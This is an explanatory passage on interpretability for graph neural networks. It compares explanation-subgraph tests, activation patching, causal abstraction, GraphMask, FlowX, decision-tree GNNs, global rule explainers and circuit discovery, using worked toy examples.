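"Ordinary training" needs a qualification, because Azzolin and colleagues chose some settings to encourage small explanations. On the digits, SMGNN's penalty on size was 100 times as strong as in their standard setup, in which it reached 90% accuracy. DIR normally keeps half or more of the graph. The results therefore show what can happen when a user pushes these models towards very small explanations, but not how common the problem is at milder settings. A strong penalty can also reduce accuracy. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports that SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs was around 95% to 97% with weak penalties and 81% with the strongest.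 But on the digits most of the accuracy remained, so a user who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

EST can reject faithful explanations, because removing about half of a graph may produce a graph unlike the training data, and a single strange result among the 50 is enough to reject an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk to catch more misleading explanations. The risk matters most for the molecules, where random deletion leaves fragments that could not exist. The check with sufficient explanations covered only the digits and the coloured nodes, so some of the 65% and 75% of explanations rejected on the mutagenicity data may have been faithful.

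The test also cannot detect irrelevant material in an explanation. GSAT got a perfect result on the film reviews only because it marked every word, which left no words outside the explanation for the test to vary.

Even a small explanation that passes can leave out much of what the model does. Suppose a model counts the red and blue nodes directly and receives the graph with seven red and five blue nodes. Any five of the red nodes pass the full test, because deleting other nodes cannot leave more than five blue ones. The test only deletes nodes, so it does not cover the graph with three more blue nodes, which would change the model's answer. A user who saw five red nodes marked would not learn that the model compares the number of red nodes with the number of blue nodes.

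## From a list of important parts to a mechanism

An explanation that marks every cause of a prediction is still incomplete, because a list of causes does not describe how they combine. Suppose four GNNs all give "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 for a molecule with a nitro group and a carbon ring. The table shows their outputs for every combination of the two parts.

| Nitro group | Ring | Both needed | Either enough | Both or neither | Uses neither part |
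|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The "both needed" and "either enough" models depend on the same two parts. An explanation subgraph that contains both parts gets the same scores on both models, because in each one removing the subgraph lowers the output by 0.7 and keeping only the subgraph leaves the output unchanged.

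Removing one part at a time distinguishes these two models, but it cannot distinguish "both needed" from "both or neither", or "either enough" from a model that uses neither part. To tell all four apart, a researcher must also remove both parts together. With ten parts the table would have 1,024 rows, so for most graphs a researcher has to find a rule that predicts the untested rows from the tested ones.

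### What recovering a mechanism requires

A mechanism consists of the parts of a computation and how they combine to produce the output. To recover one, a researcher must identify the network's internal variables, which are the quantities it computes between input and output, and find where it stores them. The researcher must then state a rule for how these variables combine, set them to new values, separately and together, and show that the rule correctly predicts the resulting outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the first part of this work reverse engineering, which means splitting a network into components and working out what each one does.

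Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and activation functions already give a complete account of its mechanism, but people can't understand the network at that level. Their theory defines when a simpler algorithm faithfully describes the network. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

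The standard way to make such a change is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves an internal value. They run it again on a second input, overwrite that internal value with the saved one, and let the network finish. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's. In early experiments of this type, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared 14 intermediate variables of a simple causal model with locations in 11 layers of the language model BERT.

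### Houses and cycles

A small hypothetical GNN separates five-node houses from five-node cycles. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, which joins its two shoulders and gives each of them three connections. Every other node in either shape has two. Every node starts with the number 1. In the only round of message passing, each node adds up its neighbours' numbers, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative result with 0. The shoulders of a house therefore get 1, and all other nodes get 0. The readout adds these values, and their total $T$ is 2 for a house and 0 for a cycle.

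Two versions of the model differ only in the last step. The strict version computes $T - 1.5$ and the lenient version $T - 0.5$, and both predict "house" if the result is positive. Both classify every house and cycle correctly. Their raw outputs always differ by 1, so gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values computed from those outputs are identical.

An interchange intervention can distinguish them by matching the nodes of a cycle with those of a house in order around the ring, then copying values from the cycle into the house after the round of message passing.

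| Values copied from the cycle | $T$ | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | House | House |
| Left shoulder | 1 | Cycle | House |
| Right shoulder | 1 | Cycle | House |
| Both shoulders | 0 | Cycle | Cycle |

The algorithm "predict a house if both shoulders have a third connection" matches the strict model in all four rows but the lenient model in only two. The algorithm "predict a house if either shoulder has a third connection" matches the lenient model in all four.

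The difference matters on new graphs. If someone attaches an extra node to a cycle, the node it connects to now has three connections, so $T$ becomes 1. The strict model still predicts "cycle", but the lenient one predicts "house". A developer who knew the mechanism could foresee this mistake, but one who had only the importance scores for ordinary houses and cycles could not.

The direction of copying also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that inserting values that break a behaviour finds both parts when both are needed, but neither when either is enough. Inserting values that restore the behaviour does the reverse. In the strict model, copying one shoulder's value from a house into a cycle doesn't change the prediction, but copying one from a cycle into a house does.

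Swapping one variable at a time can also miss how variables interact. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves this for idealised networks in which each variable feeds linearly into the next and the output can be any cubic formula in the variables. With two variables, single swaps give no information about 30% of the formula's independent components, and with five variables about 71%. The problem was milder in real language models. In 185 runs, single swaps could in principle distinguish all the cubic formulas tested, but in 171 of the runs the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when the researchers changed both variables together. In a direct test of one well-studied pair of components in GPT-2, changing the first altered the second's effect by a median of only 2.6%. Effects measured one at a time can therefore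 still hold when another variable changes, but checking this requires changing the variables together.

### Scoring messages inside a GNN

Some GNN explainers examine the network's internal computation but aren't designed to recover a whole mechanism. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, which predicts whether the GNN needs the message on each edge in each layer. GraphMask replaces unneeded messages with a learned baseline but keeps the edges, because deleting them could disrupt a GNN that is sensitive to the number of neighbours.

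Their toy task resembles comparing red and blue nodes. A central node has 6 to 12 coloured edges, and a GNN predicts whether one given colour is more common than another. The trained model is always right, which requires counting both colours. The table shows how well each method recovered the edges of those two colours.

| Method | Share of marked edges that are correct | Share of correct edges that are marked |
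|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 17% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88% | 94% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 97% | 26% |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | 99% | 100% |

GNNExplainer typically kept a single edge of the winning colour, because the model gives the same answer when it has one edge of that colour and none of the other. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The search starts from a known prediction and finds a small graph that would produce it, rather than the part of the graph the model used. GraphMask avoids this by training one small network to decide which edges to keep in all graphs. That network's only input is what the GNN has computed so far, so it can't use the final prediction to discard the losing colour.

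In a question-answering model with three GNN layers, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that about half of the messages GraphMask kept were in the first layer. GNNExplainer assigned that layer only 4% of its importance, yet removing the layer reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer. GraphMask thus shows in which layers an edge matters. But even its near-perfect result on the toy task is a list of edges of two colours, and a reader would still have to work out that the model compares how many edges there are of each colour.

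Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *FlowX*, score whole routes that messages take through the layers. In their example, a planner who wants to build an overpass at a jammed junction needs to know which incoming road feeds which outgoing one. Marking the roads into and out of the junction does not show this.

A route is hard to test, however, because removing one also cuts others. FlowX removes one edge from one layer at a time, in random order, and divides each change in output equally among the routes cut. In the four-node graph A–B–C–D, removing the second-round message from B to A lowers A's output from 6 to 3 and cuts three routes. If this removal comes first, each route gets a score of 1, including C→B→A, which carried nothing. Averaging over many orders reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, so a route's score depends partly on the equal division.

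### A GNN made of decision trees

Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, build a network that people can read instead of trying to interpret an ordinary one after training. In their model, each node is in one of at most ten states instead of holding a vector of numbers. After training, they replace every small neural network inside the GNN with a decision tree. The trees split only on which state a node is in, how many of its neighbours are in a certain state, and whether more neighbours are in one state than in another.

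After pruning, the model for BA-2Motifs has about 13 decisions and classifies every test graph correctly. Its last tree predicts "house" if at least five nodes are in the state that marks a house, and "cycle" otherwise, so the model identifies a cycle only by the absence of a house. The model for Tree-Cycles recognises a cycle node by its neighbours with exactly two connections. This works because, outside the cycles, only the root of the tree has two connections. The model decides after two layers, which are too few for any node to receive messages from the whole six-node cycle.

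The final model consists of these trees, so they are its mechanism. They don't show how an ordinary GIN trained on the same data works, since it could reach the same accuracy in another way. The trees are also somewhat less accurate on harder data. The pruned model classified 74% of the mutagenicity molecules correctly, compared with 81% for a GIN. Müller and colleagues note that the trees are hard to fit when nodes have many input features, as in citation networks.

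### Rules for a whole class

Global explainers describe how a GNN treats a whole class, sometimes with a logical rule. In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier global explainers on eight node-classification datasets. They measured fidelity as the share of test nodes on which the rule agrees with the GNN.

| Explainer | Datasets with a usable rule | Fidelity on those | Failures on the others |
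|---|---|---|---|
| GNNInterpreter | 3 | 47–50% | Could not match its subgraphs to nodes with continuous features |
| GCNeuron | 5 | 50–56% | Ran out of memory |
| GLGExplainer | 2 | 22–30% | Found no formula (3) or ran out of memory (3) |
| GnnXemplar | 8 | 78–93% | None |

The three earlier methods were designed for classifying small graphs such as molecules, so this was a hard test. They look for subgraphs that recur exactly, which are rare in large networks whose nodes have detailed features. GnnXemplar instead picks representative nodes from dense regions of the GNN's internal vectors. A large language model then writes a rule for each node in code, revises the rule where its predictions differ from the GNN's, and translates it into plain English.

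A rule can have high fidelity without describing the model's mechanism. In the three-node example, the rule "predict +1 if $c$ is positive" agrees with the model on every graph, although the model computes $a - b$ and ignores $c$. GnnXemplar's rules can also refer to the classes that the GNN predicts for neighbouring nodes. Those predictions are outputs of the GNN rather than inputs to it, so they cannot cause its prediction for the node being explained.

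Such rules can still expose errors. In one dataset of users, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule associated inactive users with inactive neighbours. Armgaan and colleagues checked the predictions and found that the GNN was wrongly labelling the neighbours as inactive too. They acknowledge that their method still cannot provide a detailed understanding of the model's mechanism.

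### Circuits in GNNs

Researchers have traced circuits, small sets of internal connections that perform a task, in many language models but in very few GNNs. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) describe *MINAR* as, to their knowledge, the first attempt at automated circuit discovery in GNNs. MINAR uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection between individual neurons, then builds a circuit from complete paths between input and output.

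The first experiment used a two-layer GNN trained to compute shortest distances from a starting node. For each node, the classical Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge and keeps the smallest sum. Among the network's 18,240 connections, MINAR found a circuit of 10, the smallest that theory allows. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.055, compared with 0.058 for the whole network, and removing it raised the error to about 21,871.

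A second GNN also had to predict whether a node is reachable from the start. It did so perfectly on the test graphs, but the circuit showed that it had not learned a separate search. It calculated

$$\text{reachability score} = 2.65 - 0.29 \times \text{internal distance},$$

so it treats a node as reachable if its internal distance is below about 9. This formula names an internal variable, gives its role and makes a testable prediction: a node that is connected to the start only by a very long route should count as unreachable. No list of important nodes and edges would reveal that threshold.

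These cases are favourable because the tasks have known algorithms and the training method pushed unneeded weights towards zero. In a denser GNN trained on seven algorithmic tasks, He and colleagues found circuits that overlapped for related tasks, but they did not reduce them to formulas. MINAR compares each graph with a corrupted copy that has the same nodes and edges but different features, so it would need another kind of comparison to study houses and cycles, which differ only in their edges.

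Other recent work uses related methods but does not recover a GNN's mechanism. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combine a model's attention weights into a map of how information flows between nodes. They found that models with similar accuracy can have very different maps. But they did not intervene on the flows, so the maps show where a model could have got its information, not what changed its output. *Introducing Diminutive Causal Structure into Graph Representation Learning* (2024) uses interchange interventions to train a GNN towards a known causal structure rather than to explain a trained one. Tan, Maynard and Scholtes (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, use GNNs and an adapted PGExplainer to find circuits in transformers. No published work seems to have used patching to recover the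 mechanism of a GNN that classifies molecules or other real graphs.

### When a list of causes is enough

Most users arguably don't need a mechanism. An investigator reviewing an account that a GNN flagged as fraudulent wants to know which transactions led to the flag, and doesn't need a formula about hidden units. A list of causes is enough here if someone has confirmed it by changing those transactions and rerunning the model.

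A list of important parts isn't enough when the user wants to change several of them. A chemist who learns that a nitro group and a ring both cause a prediction still doesn't know whether removing only one will change the prediction. The chemist can find out by running the model on all four combinations of keeping or removing each part, without studying the model's internal variables.

Internal variables matter when the question extends to untested graphs. The investigator can check one flagged account at a time, but a developer deciding whether the same model will work in another country, where accounts connect in different patterns, needs to know what the model counts and where its thresholds lie.
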